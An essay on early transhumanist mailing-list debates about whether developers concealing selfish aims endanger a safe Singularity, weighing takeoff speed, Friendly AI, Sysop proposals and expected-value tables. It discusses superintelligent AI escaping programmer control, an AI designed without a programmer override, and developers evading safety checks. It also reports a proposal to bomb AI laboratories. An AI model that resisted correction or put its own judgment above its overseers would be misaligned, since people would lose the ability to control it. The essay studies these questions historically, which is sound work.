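# Whether AI developers who hide selfish aims behind an altruistic mission are a serious threat to a safe Singularity

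## The question and the people who first argued about it

The Singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human minds exist and begin to drive further progress themselves. A safe Singularity leaves humanity alive, free and better off. From about 1999, a small group of people who hoped to bring about a safe Singularity argued on two internet mailing lists about whether the private motives of whoever builds the first superintelligent machine endanger everyone else. In the strongest version of the worry, a founder spends years using an altruistic public mission to attract trust, staff and money, while intending all along to keep the gains for themselves.

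In 1959, before the mailing lists existed, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine good enough at design could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be utopia or extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, collected this and other early passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), including Good's 1970 advice to watch the motivation of such machines, as one should with politicians. People on the mailing lists later extended this concern to include the engineers' motives.

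### The lists and the institute

The Extropians mailing list opened in 1991. Its members were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the present limits of the human body and mind, and many were also libertarians. lukeprog credits the list with hundreds of discussions of ideas that Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel later developed in public writings. The subscribers agreed to keep the early years private, and the public archive goes back only to 1996, so the public can't read anything they may have said before then about founders and their motives.

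Yudkowsky, a young self-taught AI theorist, wanted something more practical. In April 1999 he announced a separate list for "Singularitarians". In the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he praised the Extropians for their intelligence and passed on a repeated complaint that they spent too little time on what to do now. A better-known list, SL4, followed. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a future technology is. One early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people were incoherent about technology too many levels beyond what they already knew, and started the list for those who could discuss it coherently.

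In July 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Within half a year, he had set up both this organisation, which needed donors to trust it, and a forum where people asked whom to trust with a superintelligence.

A writer using the name den Otter thought a rational person would delay the Singularity until he could go through it himself, and argued with Yudkowsky about this for at least a year. Michael Lorrey wanted to test candidates for superhuman power and admit only the trustworthy. Yudkowsky named Lee Daniel Crocker as the kind of altruist people would choose, but Crocker replied that he would not choose himself. In the thread *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* (2002), Eugen Leitl objected to any machine having absolute control, even a benevolent one. Bill Hibbard, a computer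 scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized the institute in his *SIAI critique* (2003) for leaving politics out of the making of safe AI.

Goertzel was building AI himself. By the time of the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue* (2012), he chaired the AI company Novamente and had founded a conference series on artificial general intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson had written in the magazine *Extropy* (1994) about uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, where its owner or others could then enhance it.

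### Why the speed of takeoff matters

A seed AI is an AI built to understand and improve its own design. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) that it would start out less intelligent than a human, redesign itself to become more intelligent, and use the added intelligence for the next redesign, until it passed human ability. A very fast climb from roughly human ability to far above it is called a hard takeoff.

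Yudkowsky explained the commercial consequence on SL4 in December 2004, in reply to an essay by the developer Justin Corwin. Corwin had described AI advancing through a series of plateaus, which would leave time to sell products along the way. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2004), Yudkowsky granted that a developer might enjoy a profitable decade if AI improved only as fast as people built faster computers. But he argued that the decade would never come if AI could begin to improve itself at some threshold below human level. Ordinary events could trigger this, such as an AI at the threshold absorbing the Internet, or earning a billion dollars and the directors buying it a new supercomputer.

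In a slow takeoff, a selfish developer has to contend with rivals who have comparable machines, customers who can leave, employees who can talk, and governments, and he has years in which he might make a mistake. In a hard takeoff, the first project over the threshold outpaces all of these. The goals its programmers have built in by then are the ones that count, and outsiders may get no chance to correct them. There would also be few programmers. Yudkowsky expected the institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people, including publicists, and thought that a group funded at this level could probably succeed if it had unlimited time.

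The argument depends on the Singularity developing quickly, and not everyone on the lists accepted that it would. When Hibbard and SIAI were arguing in 2003, Goertzel suggested that a key difference was how quickly each side expected the Singularity to develop. Hanson later debated fast takeoff with Yudkowsky at length, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) published their exchanges as a book.

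The threat also depends on whether developers can determine what the machine wants. With uploading there is little doubt about this, at least at first, because the ambitious person becomes the superintelligence, but an AI is a separate mind. A contributor to the thread *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000) conceded that some force might push all sufficiently advanced minds towards the same goals, in which case nobody could change the outcome, good or bad. If no such force exists, the contributor argued, it should be possible to build a mind that keeps following its original instructions because it has nothing better to do.

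Yudkowsky used the term Friendly AI for an AI whose own goals are benevolent towards humans. Much of the early discussion of it concerned the Sysop, an imagined superintelligence that acts as the world's operating system, giving everyone resources and preventing them from harming each other. On the Extropians list, Samantha Atkins doubted that a Sysop could settle human conflicts without having experienced human life. Yudkowsky began his reply, *Re: Goals* (2000), by conceding that he needed to write up Friendly AI properly, and he did so the following year in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. One of his design aims was programmer independence, which meant that the AI's final values should give its makers no more weight than anyone else. A selfish developer could leave out that aim while following every other part of the design.

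### Open egoists, concealed egoists and altruists who change

Den Otter is the model example of an open egoist, someone who says that he pursues his own interest. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), he argued that a Singularity is acceptable only if "you personally transcend", because any superhuman Power other than yourself is unpredictable and has you entirely at its mercy. Such candour makes others distrustful, and Yudkowsky (1999), replying in the same thread, thought no one would ever trust den Otter.

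A concealed egoist wants what den Otter wanted but professes an altruistic mission, which can win him the trust and money that an open egoist loses. He knows the mission is a cover story. A founder who has convinced himself that his own enrichment serves mankind is not lying, though he may do just as much harm.

A sincere altruist may also change. In a message that Lorrey (1999) quoted in the same thread, Crocker wrote that he was an altruist because he could not get what he wanted without cooperation, and that his attitude would probably change if he no longer needed it. He added that as a superintelligence he would be more committed to rationality than to humanity if the two conflicted over the best use of some people's atoms. Lorrey hoped to hold such people to their word with built-in restrictions until about 10,000 others had been uploaded to balance them.

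A developer's aims can change before he has superhuman powers. Yudkowsky warned Corwin that a researcher who spends his days arguing with venture capitalists comes to care about their questions and loses track of human survival, which they never ask about. Corwin had written that safety informed his interest in AI only "secondarily", and Yudkowsky demanded to know what came first. Yudkowsky was suspicious, but he was asking about a ranking of motives that Corwin had volunteered.

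Crocker published his conditions. Someone with the same conditions who professed unconditional love of mankind would be a concealed egoist, but might behave just as Crocker did until he no longer needed anybody. Distinguishing concealed egoists from sincere people still matters for remedies, because an investigator might catch someone lying about his aims, but would find nothing hidden in a sincere person whose values change later.

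The closest thing to an early statement of the worry about concealed motives comes from den Otter, himself an open egoist. Lorrey had proposed screening candidates for uploading with lie detectors and voice-stress analysis, followed by something like an oath of office. Den Otter (1999) replied on 25 March that this would catch the bad liars and the openly unstable but "leave the really dangerous types". He argued that enough money and intelligence can beat any lie detector and that investigators take bribes. He also doubted that the rich and powerful would submit to screening, or that anyone could be sure of having screened them all. He added that even the most benevolent person might turn murderous after the transition, so an honest pass would guarantee little.

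Den Otter, however, was talking about people who want to be uploaded, and about a single examination. He did not describe the head of an AI project sustaining a false mission for years. No early post describing this has been found, though the SL4 archive is large and may contain one. The full question is reconstructed from these exchanges. People around SIAI later asked something similar. *AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis*, a list of open strategic problems, includes "How can we be sure a Friendly AI development team will be altruistic?"

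### A large risk, or a large share of the risk

Whether concealed egoists are a "significant threat" depends on what "significant" means. It can mean that the threat is probable enough to worry about, or that it makes up much of the total danger. A threat can easily be significant in one sense but not the other.

Yudkowsky's figures from March 1999, which den Otter quoted in order to dispute them, can illustrate the difference between a threat's share of the total risk and its absolute size. Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. His main fear was a war fought with nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. He expected that war before 2015, and the first seed AI to transcend only around 2020. Suppose, for illustration, that selfish developers accounted for five of the seventy percentage points of doom. That is about 7% of the total risk, so a donor who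 could fund only one cause might sensibly choose another. But it is also a one-in-twenty chance of ruin for everybody, which no one would tolerate from a nuclear reactor. If the total risk were instead 2% and selfish developers accounted for half of it, they would be a dominant part of a fairly small danger.

Tactics depend on how much of the danger comes from reaching the Singularity late. Yudkowsky told den Otter that with odds so poor, he was not being picky about what kind of Singularity he would accept. That position is reasonable if nearly all the danger lies in delay, but it also leaves less time to examine the people who are hurrying.

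Developers can also threaten a safe Singularity through incompetence rather than selfishness. Michael Wilson (2004), writing on SL4, called "Goertzel-style" experimentation unforgivably reckless. He accused Goertzel of carelessness with other people's lives and did not mention greed. A safe Singularity has to leave people free and better off, so a selfish developer can prevent one without killing anyone, for instance by keeping everyone else alive as dependants.

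### What the movement asked of its members

Yudkowsky published *The Singularitarian Principles* on 1 January 2000 and revised it in April 2001. It is the closest thing the movement had to a code. Four of its principles define a Singularitarian, and the rest describe a typical one. The principle that bears on selfishness, Globalism, is one of the four.

Globalism does not require altruism. "You can be in it for the godhood", Yudkowsky wrote, provided you believe that godhood is available to everyone else. A Singularitarian may even expect whoever builds AI first to rule the universe, as long as he would accept another Singularitarian building it first. Someone who expects the first upload to exclude the rest of humanity, and who wants to be that upload, is not a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky compared this to libertarians, who qualify by advocating liberty for everybody even if they privately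 care only about their own.

Yudkowsky did not offer this rule as a test of character, and it would be a weak one. He chose the word "advocate" over "want" so that people's reasons would not matter. He does ask for a real willingness to share humanity's fate, but the document gives no way to check it, and someone hiding selfish aims will advocate a Singularity for all as loudly as anyone. He did not worry more about this because he was confident that such a powerful technology would treat all humans alike, since the differences between them would be too small to matter. The rule was partly meant to protect the movement from hijackers, who might get all of it "correctly called Nazis".

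Other principles make policing harder still. Under Independence, Singularitarians are "bound together by shared ulterior motives", and no one, including the Singularity Institute, has authority over anyone else. If Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan and Bob hires Carol to write the AI, each is using the others to pursue their own goal, and no one owes gratitude or obedience. Outsiders may help too, even with "a dark ulterior motive the Singularitarians can unwittingly serve". Nonsuppression forbids members to sabotage or ban one another's technologies unless a project deliberately moves against them first. A member who merely suspected a rival of selfish aims could do little more than argue with him and try to win over his staff. Yet Yudkowsky's ethical argument for Nonsuppression, that beings with evolved human emotions should not trust themselves without safeguards, applies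 as much to people who build a technology as to the would-be suppressors he used it against.

*The Plan to Singularity* deals much less with motives than with conduct. Yudkowsky set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, for a seed AI and proposed a nonprofit institute funded first by foundation grants and later by Silicon Valley millionaires. He planned to present the full case to programmers and internet tycoons. In the easiest and safest scenario, politicians would not interfere, the centres of technophobia would be worrying about something else, and the supercomputer vendors would either believe in the project or knowingly ignore it when the time came to run the final program. He doubted that things would go so quietly, and wrote that supporters should be prepared to oppose regulation of AI development and to evade it if it passed, moving the work to Australia or China if necessary.

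Yudkowsky published all of this under his own name, and none of it was a cover story. He saw little point in toning down the advanced websites, since opponents would accuse the movement of plotting the end of humanity whether or not it admitted to anything. But a project run this way would be hard for an outsider to inspect, whatever its leaders wanted. The plan originally called for open-source development to attract free labour and bright ideas, which would also have let anyone read the core code. In a note added to the top of the document after July 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute no longer planned to use an open-source method and that a private research team would design the seed AI.

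## The case that selfish developers are a minor threat

A private team that outsiders cannot inspect is less alarming if selfish people would build the same machine as unselfish ones. Yudkowsky spent much of 1999 and 2000 trying to persuade den Otter that they would. He also thought an egoist could never gather the trust and money such a project needs. Two further arguments are that people capable of building a superintelligence should also be capable of seeing why it has to be Friendly, and that an honest mistake is more likely than greed to kill everyone.

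### The dispute of March 2000

Yudkowsky began the thread *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* on 12 March 2000 by asking den Otter to resume a discussion that had lapsed some months before. He wrote that, whatever den Otter's goals were, the most rational way to serve them was to support a Sysop whose instructions left room for them, and he did not try to talk den Otter out of selfishness. Den Otter's plan was for a group to upload simultaneously, so that no member could become superhuman first and crush the rest. Yudkowsky thought somebody could realistically build a seed AI with Sysop instructions before 2015, but that nobody could upload a thousand people at once by then.

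In his next post, Yudkowsky listed for den Otter the points they agreed on. Whether a superintelligent AI would be kind or wipe everyone out was a coin flip. Nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code, and nobody knew whether such minds develop their own motives or keep the ones they start with. Yudkowsky told a third participant, sayke, that he and den Otter agreed that nobody could run away from a Power, the list's word for a superintelligent being, and that the only defence against a malevolent Power was to be one yourself.

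Yudkowsky and Den Otter disagreed about which gamble a purely selfish person should take. Yudkowsky broke this down into smaller disputes. One was whether anyone could perfect uploading before China started a nanotechnology war or Yudkowsky ran a seed AI. Another was whether uploads who could not trust each other would end up needing a Sysop anyway. The last was whether telling people about a plan to upload and then erase the rest of humanity would provoke enough opposition to stop it. Den Otter accepted the list but said that erasing the rest of humanity was optional.

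Den Otter's main objection, as in 1999, was that he would be at something else's mercy. He wrote on 13 March that nanotechnology and uploading were tools, but a superhuman AI had a mind of its own, and switching one on was Russian roulette. He would do it only if he had nothing left to lose, for instance if runaway nanomachines were eating the planet. He asked who would monitor the Sysop. He also asked how list members would react if a government proposed to implant a chip in everyone to correct harmful behaviour, and why greater intelligence should make the same arrangement acceptable. As a compromise, he suggested that synthetic minds could upload everyone, bring them all to about the same level and then shut themselves down.

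Yudkowsky replied that den Otter favoured plans that put him in control "even if it kills you". He argued that people are right to distrust governments because humans evolved to be corruptible, but that an AI has no such history. He had considered giving the programmers an override but dropped the idea because he thought the anxiety it would cause outweighed the danger of doing without it. Without an override, the maker of a Sysop would be as subject to its power as everyone else.

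He also argued that den Otter's group would end up building a Sysop anyway. Suppose a thousand people upload, grow more powerful on separate hardware and confront each other in space. If defence is stronger than attack, they are all safe, but Yudkowsky thought the history of weapons made that very unlikely. If attack is stronger, they fight until one is left. They would do better under a treaty, but none of them can trust another upload to enforce it, so they need an impartial machine, which would be a Sysop. When sayke asked what would happen if he wanted to be the treaty himself, Yudkowsky answered that he did not trust sayke, could not see his source code, and almost certainly would not trust it if he could.

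Den Otter preferred mutual assured destruction. He admitted on 15 March that it was not very stable, but he thought an evolving Sysop would not be very stable either. Yudkowsky had explained to den Otter the previous August why he expected deterrence to fail for nanotechnology. Nuclear arsenals take a long time and a lot of resources to build, so few countries have them and rivals can see them being built. With self-replicating machines, one man in a laboratory could have a complete arsenal within hours, and nothing would restrain him from striking first. Yudkowsky now said that deterrence would not work for Powers either.

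On 18 March, den Otter suggested guarding against programming mistakes by making three to ten Sysops that would act only on a majority vote, like the redundant computers in a passenger jet. Yudkowsky could see nothing that a designer could do with a group of minds but not with one. Separately designed minds might protect against such mistakes, though copies of a single design could all contain the same one.

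### Yudkowsky's numbers

On 14 March, Yudkowsky wrote that a Sysop had at least a 30% chance of working, while uploading without one had at most a 0.1% chance of working for any given person. He reduced the matter to that comparison, asking "Which is more: 0.3 or 0.001?", and treated everything den Otter and sayke had said about individuality and Big Brother as irrelevant.

Den Otter asked where the figures came from. Yudkowsky said he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". The 0.1% came from symmetry, since if a thousand people upload and only one can survive the fight, each has one chance in a thousand. When den Otter said that a number from thin air could be anything, Yudkowsky gave a range of 10% to 70% instead. This matches his August 1999 account of how his estimate varied with his mood. He said it was 30% on some days and 10% or 70% on others, and that he might as well split the difference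 and call it a coin flip.

He defended both ends of the range to den Otter. An estimate above 70% would be too confident, he argued, given how little anyone could know about such minds and given the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of older civilisations. An estimate below 10% would mean assigning more than 90% probability to advanced minds converging on hostile goals, to nobody being able to give a mind stable goals of their choosing, or to the two dangers combined, and nobody knew enough to be that sure.

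Den Otter accepted the range as "reasonable enough", though somewhat optimistic. He probably conceded too much, because a person can expect a plan to fail without being nearly sure that any one obstacle will stop it. If a Sysop depends on four independent things going right and each has an even chance, the plan has about a 6% chance of success.

Yudkowsky also estimated that a person had a 10% to 70% chance of getting 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with under a Sysop, and a 0.0000001% to 0.1% chance of getting 10⁵⁶ through uploading. He did not explain where these quantities came from. The larger quantity is a billion times the smaller, roughly what a person would gain by owning the whole Solar System instead of sharing it equally with the six billion people then alive. His lowest probability for uploading is also one in a billion.

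Multiplying each chance by its prize gives the expected number of particles, which is between 10⁴⁶ and 7 × 10⁴⁶ for the Sysop and between 10⁴⁷ and 10⁵³ for uploading. Uploading therefore has the higher expected number even when its worst case is compared with the Sysop's best. In that worst case, a one-in-a-billion chance of getting everything yields as many particles, on average, as a guaranteed billionth, and Yudkowsky could not guarantee that a Sysop would work.

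An egoist who wants as many particles as possible should therefore side with den Otter. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if extra wealth quickly loses its value to the owner. He had made this point on 13 March, when he told den Otter that nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass. The table shows how the comparison changes with the way particles are valued. Death counts as zero throughout. The logarithm is to base ten, so on that valuation 10⁴⁷ particles are worth 47 and 10⁵⁶ are worth 56.

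| How the egoist values particles | Sysop, lowest to highest | Uploading, lowest to highest | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their number | 10⁴⁶ to 7 × 10⁴⁶ | 10⁴⁷ to 10⁵³ | Uploading throughout |
| By the square root of their number | 3 × 10²² to 2 × 10²³ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁵ | Depends on the odds |
| By the logarithm of their number | 4.7 to 32.9 | 0.000000056 to 0.056 | Sysop throughout |
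| Not at all, if he survives | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.000000001 to 0.001 | Sysop throughout |

On the logarithmic scale, owning everything is worth only about a fifth more than owning a billionth of it, and the Sysop is more than 80 times as good a bet. The square-root scale also gives diminishing returns, but they are too weak to settle which bet is better. For the Sysop to be the better bet everywhere in Yudkowsky's ranges, owning everything must be worth less than 100 times as much as owning a billionth. Many people would probably value solar systems that way. Yudkowsky's comparison of 0.3 with 0.001 goes further, since it counts only survival and ignores the size of the prize.

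Diminishing returns seem to have applied to Den Otter too. Yudkowsky asked whether he would rather have one six-billionth of the Solar System for certain or a one-in-six-billion chance of all of it, which on average come to the same mass. Den Otter said he would take the certain share, but he thought the question unrealistic because his actual rivals were a small financial and technological elite, many of whom did not fully grasp the potential of the machines they were working on.

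On 24 March, den Otter added that he cared less about particles than about "threat control", and would rather fight a thousand peers than one massively superior Power. He also rejected the 0.1% estimate of an upload's chances, which is right only if all the uploads fight to the death. He thought Powers would be too intelligent for that and would probably strike a deal based on deterrence, which put an upload's chances at something like 10% to 70% as well. If he was right, each of a thousand uploads could keep about 10⁵³ particles, and at equal odds uploading would beat the Sysop by 53 to 47 even on the logarithmic scale.

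Yudkowsky's case for convergence therefore rests on his belief that Powers cannot deter each other, which neither man could test. He did have a good reply to people who were hopeful about uploading but pessimistic about AI. In September 1999 he had told den Otter that if an uploaded person could keep any of his motives while becoming a Power, programmers could copy the same pattern to make a reliably benevolent Power. So an egoist who expects to remain himself after uploading should raise his estimate of the Sysop's chances. But the same pattern might also keep a machine loyal to one owner.

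### An AI for one person

Both men compared a Sysop with uploading. The head of an AI project could instead build an AI that serves only him. If that would win him all 10⁵⁶ particles, while a shared Sysop would give him 10⁴⁷, then on the logarithmic scale he prefers the private AI whenever its chance of working is more than 47/56, or about 84%, of the Sysop's chance. If the Sysop would work 30% of the time, he would accept a private AI that works 26% of the time. Diminishing returns were decisive when the alternative was a thousand-to-one gamble, but here they give the rest of humanity little protection. The egoist will share only if selfishness makes his project noticeably more likely to fail.

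An AI built to favour its developer has to distinguish him from everyone else, and that part of the design may contain bugs. If he dies or suffers brain damage before the AI is finished, it may end up loyal to nobody. He would have trouble recruiting help, and outsiders would have a reason to stop him. If his wants are ordinary, he would also gain little from favouring himself, because a superintelligence with the resources of a solar system could satisfy them and everyone else's too.

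In *Selfish reasons for FAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, snarles (2011) asked when a researcher who cares only about things like his own status, curiosity and loved ones would choose Friendly AI. snarles assumed that controlling an unfriendly AI is at least possible, and thought that one of three things would probably follow a team's success: the organisation behind the team would take control of the technology, the technology would spread worldwide, or the team would briefly keep it to itself. Only the last could reward the researchers richly, and they would need a way to hold each other to an agreement.

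snarles derived nine conditions from this. A selfish researcher has more reason to choose Friendly AI the faster an AI can improve itself, the less extra work Friendliness takes, and the harder an unfriendly AI is to control. His reasons also grow with the difficulty of coordinating the team, preventing theft, and influencing a larger organisation that takes the technology over. Finally, it helps if Friendly AI is hard to modify for selfish ends, if legislators can easily protect it, and if the researchers would gain little from exclusive control.

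Several of these conditions fit an employee better than a founder. An employee who expects his boss or a thief to seize the machine has good reason to want one that nobody can use for private ends. A founder who controls the organisation has less reason to want this, because he would be giving up his own chance to use the machine that way.

The word "Friendly" also causes difficulty, because snarles applied it to any AI that understands human values, even if they are only one person's. A commenter, timtyler, objected that one person's preferences may include harming others, which contradicts the term's original meaning. On snarles's definition, rapid self-improvement gives an egoist a reason to want an AI that cares about him, but no reason to want one that cares about anyone else. Another commenter, DanArmak, pointed out that there are many ways to combine different people's values, and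 that people will disagree about which to use. A developer who serves only himself avoids that problem, so his AI may be easier to build than one that serves everyone.

Some egoists would lose by sharing even if they gave up no particles, because they want to stand above everyone else, rule them, or make particular people suffer. Den Otter, by contrast, wanted safety. He thought that wiping out humanity for its own sake was "hardly interesting", and that anyone who wanted to do it could do it more conveniently in a simulation. Yudkowsky told him that life under a Sysop would feel no less free than being the only Power, unless you wanted to infringe on the rights of others. That exception applies to would-be tyrants, because a Sysop exists to prevent such infringement.

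A person who wants rank cares much less about how many particles he gets than about how many everyone else gets. Suppose he values death at 0, sole rule at 1, and equality somewhere in between. Of Yudkowsky's two boxes, he would open the 0.1% one only if equality were worth less than a three-hundredth of sole rule, so even a vain man might settle for the Sysop. But if he can choose between a Sysop that works 30% of the time and a private AI that works 25% of the time, he needs only a moderate taste for superiority to take the private AI, because he prefers it as soon as equality is worth less than five-sixths of sole rule. To someone bent on revenge, equality with his enemies may be worth less than nothing. Offering either man more material wealth under a Sysop would not help, because everyone else would have it too.

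### Trust and money

On 25 March 1999 Yudkowsky also argued that nobody would give an egoist like den Otter the means to act on his calculations. He expected the first group able to upload people to be a huge organisation, which would be far more likely to choose an altruist such as Crocker. He thought den Otter had almost no chance of becoming rich enough to do it alone, and that if he did, someone would get scared and "nuke his laboratories". Yudkowsky concluded that altruism is the best strategy, even from a selfish perspective.

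Yudkowsky later mocked the appeal den Otter would have to make to volunteers, asking them to help develop nanotechnology so that the project could conquer the world and crush them like bugs. Den Otter replied that anyone who joined would get an equal chance to upload. Yudkowsky thought this was about as realistic as offering every Linux programmer a computer factory.

A selfish founder faces a serious obstacle because he needs programmers and donors, and anyone who knows that he means to keep everything has a strong reason to leave or to warn others. Outsiders who knew about his aims could also speak directly to his staff and backers. Den Otter himself suggested a similar approach in March 2000, when he proposed that concerned private groups tell the leading AI scientists and their funders that the work might wipe out humanity.

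But the argument works only against an open egoist such as den Otter. Staff and donors would take a concealed egoist for someone like Crocker, the sort of person Yudkowsky expected the huge organisation to choose. He has to keep up the deception, but he avoids the disadvantages of candour, which altruists sometimes face. Den Otter pointed out that Yudkowsky's own web pages were bound to terrify people, since they admitted a significant chance that AIs would wipe everyone out.

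Even den Otter did not intend to be fully open with everyone. For the first human tests of uploading, he preferred volunteers who did not grasp its full potential, and he expected serious gamers to queue up. He also relied on other people's ignorance, writing that most of them would "never know what hit them".

Yudkowsky's advice also has an awkward consequence: if altruism is the best strategy because other people reward it, a selfish person should act like an altruist for as long as the rewards last. On 24 March 2000, Den Otter likewise called altruism "just another survival strategy". He argued that weak, mortal creatures who depend on each other need to compromise, but that altruism becomes redundant once a superintelligence can safely eliminate all competition.

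Yudkowsky said that his altruism did not come from his upbringing or romantic emotions. He said he had questioned all his motives and found that selfishness made even less sense. He may have been right about himself while den Otter was right about others, and donors would have trouble telling sincere altruists from selfish developers.

### Whether the ablest researchers will get there first

Designing a mind that can improve its own design seems to require an extremely good understanding of minds. People with that understanding should also see that a superintelligence with carelessly chosen goals would kill everyone, including them, so even selfish developers would want to prevent that. If ability also tends to bring good character, the people running the leading project should be fairly trustworthy.

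Yudkowsky believed something like this about people. In August 1999 he predicted that better ways of enhancing human intelligence would shift the odds towards his side, because he would "have friends". Den Otter agreed that geniuses seemed to have a lot in common, but he was not sure that upgrading a normal person would have the same effect. In his 2004 reply to Corwin, Yudkowsky rejected, at least for humans, the cliché that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or benevolence. He added that defending this view had led him to mistakenly expect the same of AIs.

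However, a general tendency among clever people gives little protection against one clever founder who lacks it. The argument also assumes that only the ablest developers can succeed, which Yudkowsky himself came to doubt. He told Corwin that hacking together a self-improving AI was hard, but easier than making a Friendly one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he warned that more computing power reduces how brilliant a programmer must be to wipe out humanity, but does not help with Friendliness. Alex_Altair's wiki page *Creating Friendly AI* similarly says that programmers with less understanding may be able to build some kind of AI by brute force, but that a Friendly one depends on design and understanding.

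Yudkowsky also allowed for this possibility in his later debate with Hanson. Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary* describes one path he considered possible, which begins with researchers who are good at finding tricks that work but only partly understand minds. Their AI is less intelligent than they are, but much faster. It finds a series of improvements to itself, gains insight into intelligence and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky thought only researchers with strong insight could plausibly produce a Friendly AI, but he did not say they would be first.

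Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, also gave some evidence about the people who wanted to try. He recalled meeting a would-be creator of human-level AI who had funding and was a creationist. He had earlier more or less persuaded another researcher to take Friendliness into account, so such people could sometimes learn. But a commenter on the essay thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, and so a team that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race.

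Even if the most capable team wins, its ability shows only that it understands the need for an AI that will not kill it. A capable egoist can understand this as well as a capable altruist can, and can choose to make the AI friendly to himself. Selecting for ability excludes incompetent developers, who may be most of the danger, but ability also makes a selfish founder more effective.

### Error and malice

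*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* is mainly about how a well-meaning person can cause a catastrophe. In late 2002, Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would really have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He had acknowledged the risk of a fundamental mistake and argued carefully for accepting it. He now thought that taking the risk would have killed him. He wrote that a nice person who follows the rules of science can still die of a mistake, and that the best available project can too, because being better than the alternatives does not make it good enough.

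Yudkowsky's dispute with den Otter took place during the six years when, by his own account, he failed to update his views. In March 2000 he had said that a self-improving AI should teach itself to rise above programmer error. Den Otter replied that this would be true only if its makers got the basics right. "I'll answer for that", Yudkowsky wrote. Nobody in that exchange was hiding a selfish aim, and two years later Yudkowsky, the altruist, was worried about his own plan. His worry also casts doubt on the claim that nobody could justify putting the Sysop's chances below 10%.

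*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives a more general reason to worry about error before selfishness. Without a technical solution to Friendliness, the designer's wishes make no difference. If a greedy developer and a saintly one both fail to control their AI, the result is the same, and the greedy developer dies with everyone else. Greed can cause harm of its own only after somebody has solved the technical problem.

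The argument from error is strongest when developers know least about controlling their AI. Suppose 90% of possible projects would lose control of their AI, and selfish people run a fifth of the rest. Selfish people would then cause two disasters for every 90 caused by error, or about 2% of the total. If better methods cut the failures to 20%, and selfish people still ran a fifth of the successful projects, they would cause 16 disasters for every 20 caused by error, or 44%. The better methods would make the world much safer overall, but the founders' motives would matter far more.

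People may also exaggerate the danger from villains because of how they judge disasters. Hanson's post of 9 December 2008 on "the bad guy bias" described a human tendency to see tragedies as worse when agents cause them, according to the summary by MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] The Bad Guy Bias*. Mailing list members with this bias would find a treacherous founder more gripping than a programming error, regardless of how likely each was.

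That is a good reason to distrust one's own alarm, but it does not show how many treacherous founders there are. Selfish developers also deserve some extra attention because, unlike a programming error, a person who wants to keep an AI for himself might look for a way around the next safety check. Better engineering reduces mistakes, but it does not help if the person in charge of it wants the wrong result.

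Few founders are likely to want human extinction, but their motives could still matter. *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway on Purpose* attributes the risk to people who use AI to harm humanity for selfish reasons while persuading themselves that they are benefiting it.

Selfish motives can also cause technical errors. In Yudkowsky's account, an AI researcher who says "I'm not ready to write code" loses status with both the public and his colleagues, and some researchers had already raised venture capital by promising returns in five years. He thought these people were more afraid of a rival finishing first than of killing six billion people by mistake. He admitted that he had kept going partly out of fear for his own status. If a founder rushes to protect his reputation or satisfy his investors and loses control of the AI, the immediate cause would be a technical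 mistake, but his private interests would have contributed to it.

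## The case that no developer should be trusted with the decision

If a founder loses control of his AI, whether through greed or an honest mistake, most of the people who die will be people he never asked to accept the risk. Some members of the lists thought this mattered more than his motives. They held that nobody may stake everyone's life on a project without some outside check, however good their intentions. On this view, telling a concealed egoist from a sincere altruist is less urgent.

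### "Eugene's nuclear threat"

In September 2000, Eugen Leitl told the Extropians list that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if they posed a convincing threat. He thought this should be standard procedure for dangers on the scale of Armageddon. Yudkowsky asked in *Eugene's nuclear threat* (2000) whether Leitl was so sure that he knew better than the people running those facilities. He also asked whether Leitl would still bomb them if they understood enough to have created an AI, had devoted considerable time to Friendliness, and believed the chances were as good as they would ever get.

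Yudkowsky had also written that scientists and engineers are mostly benevolent and that he was willing to trust to good intentions. Within an hour he corrected himself, saying that he trusted their intentions but was not willing to rely on those alone, because the work "also takes competence". He was not very enthusiastic about the competence of whoever would build the first AI, but he thought he had no choice, since any attempt at coercion would make things worse. This conceded a good deal to Leitl, because it left outsiders dependent on people they had not chosen and whose competence they could not judge.

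Leitl argued that his policy, if mistaken, would kill some researchers, whereas a mistake by the researchers would kill everyone within millions of light years. Yudkowsky replied that only the Earth was at stake, because if one planet could do that much damage, some older civilisation would already have done it to us. He added that a mistake by Leitl could leave humanity to be wiped out by grey goo (runaway self-replicating nanomachines). Leitl answered that he would bomb credible grey goo developers too.

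Hal Finney, another list member, pointed out that Leitl was assuming four things: the researchers' method would produce an AI, the AI would keep improving without hitting a bottleneck, it would want to wipe out humans, and it would succeed. But even if each step had only one chance in ten, the project would have one chance in ten thousand of killing six billion people, which is 600,000 expected deaths. On a simple head count, that would justify Leitl in bombing almost any AI laboratory in the world.

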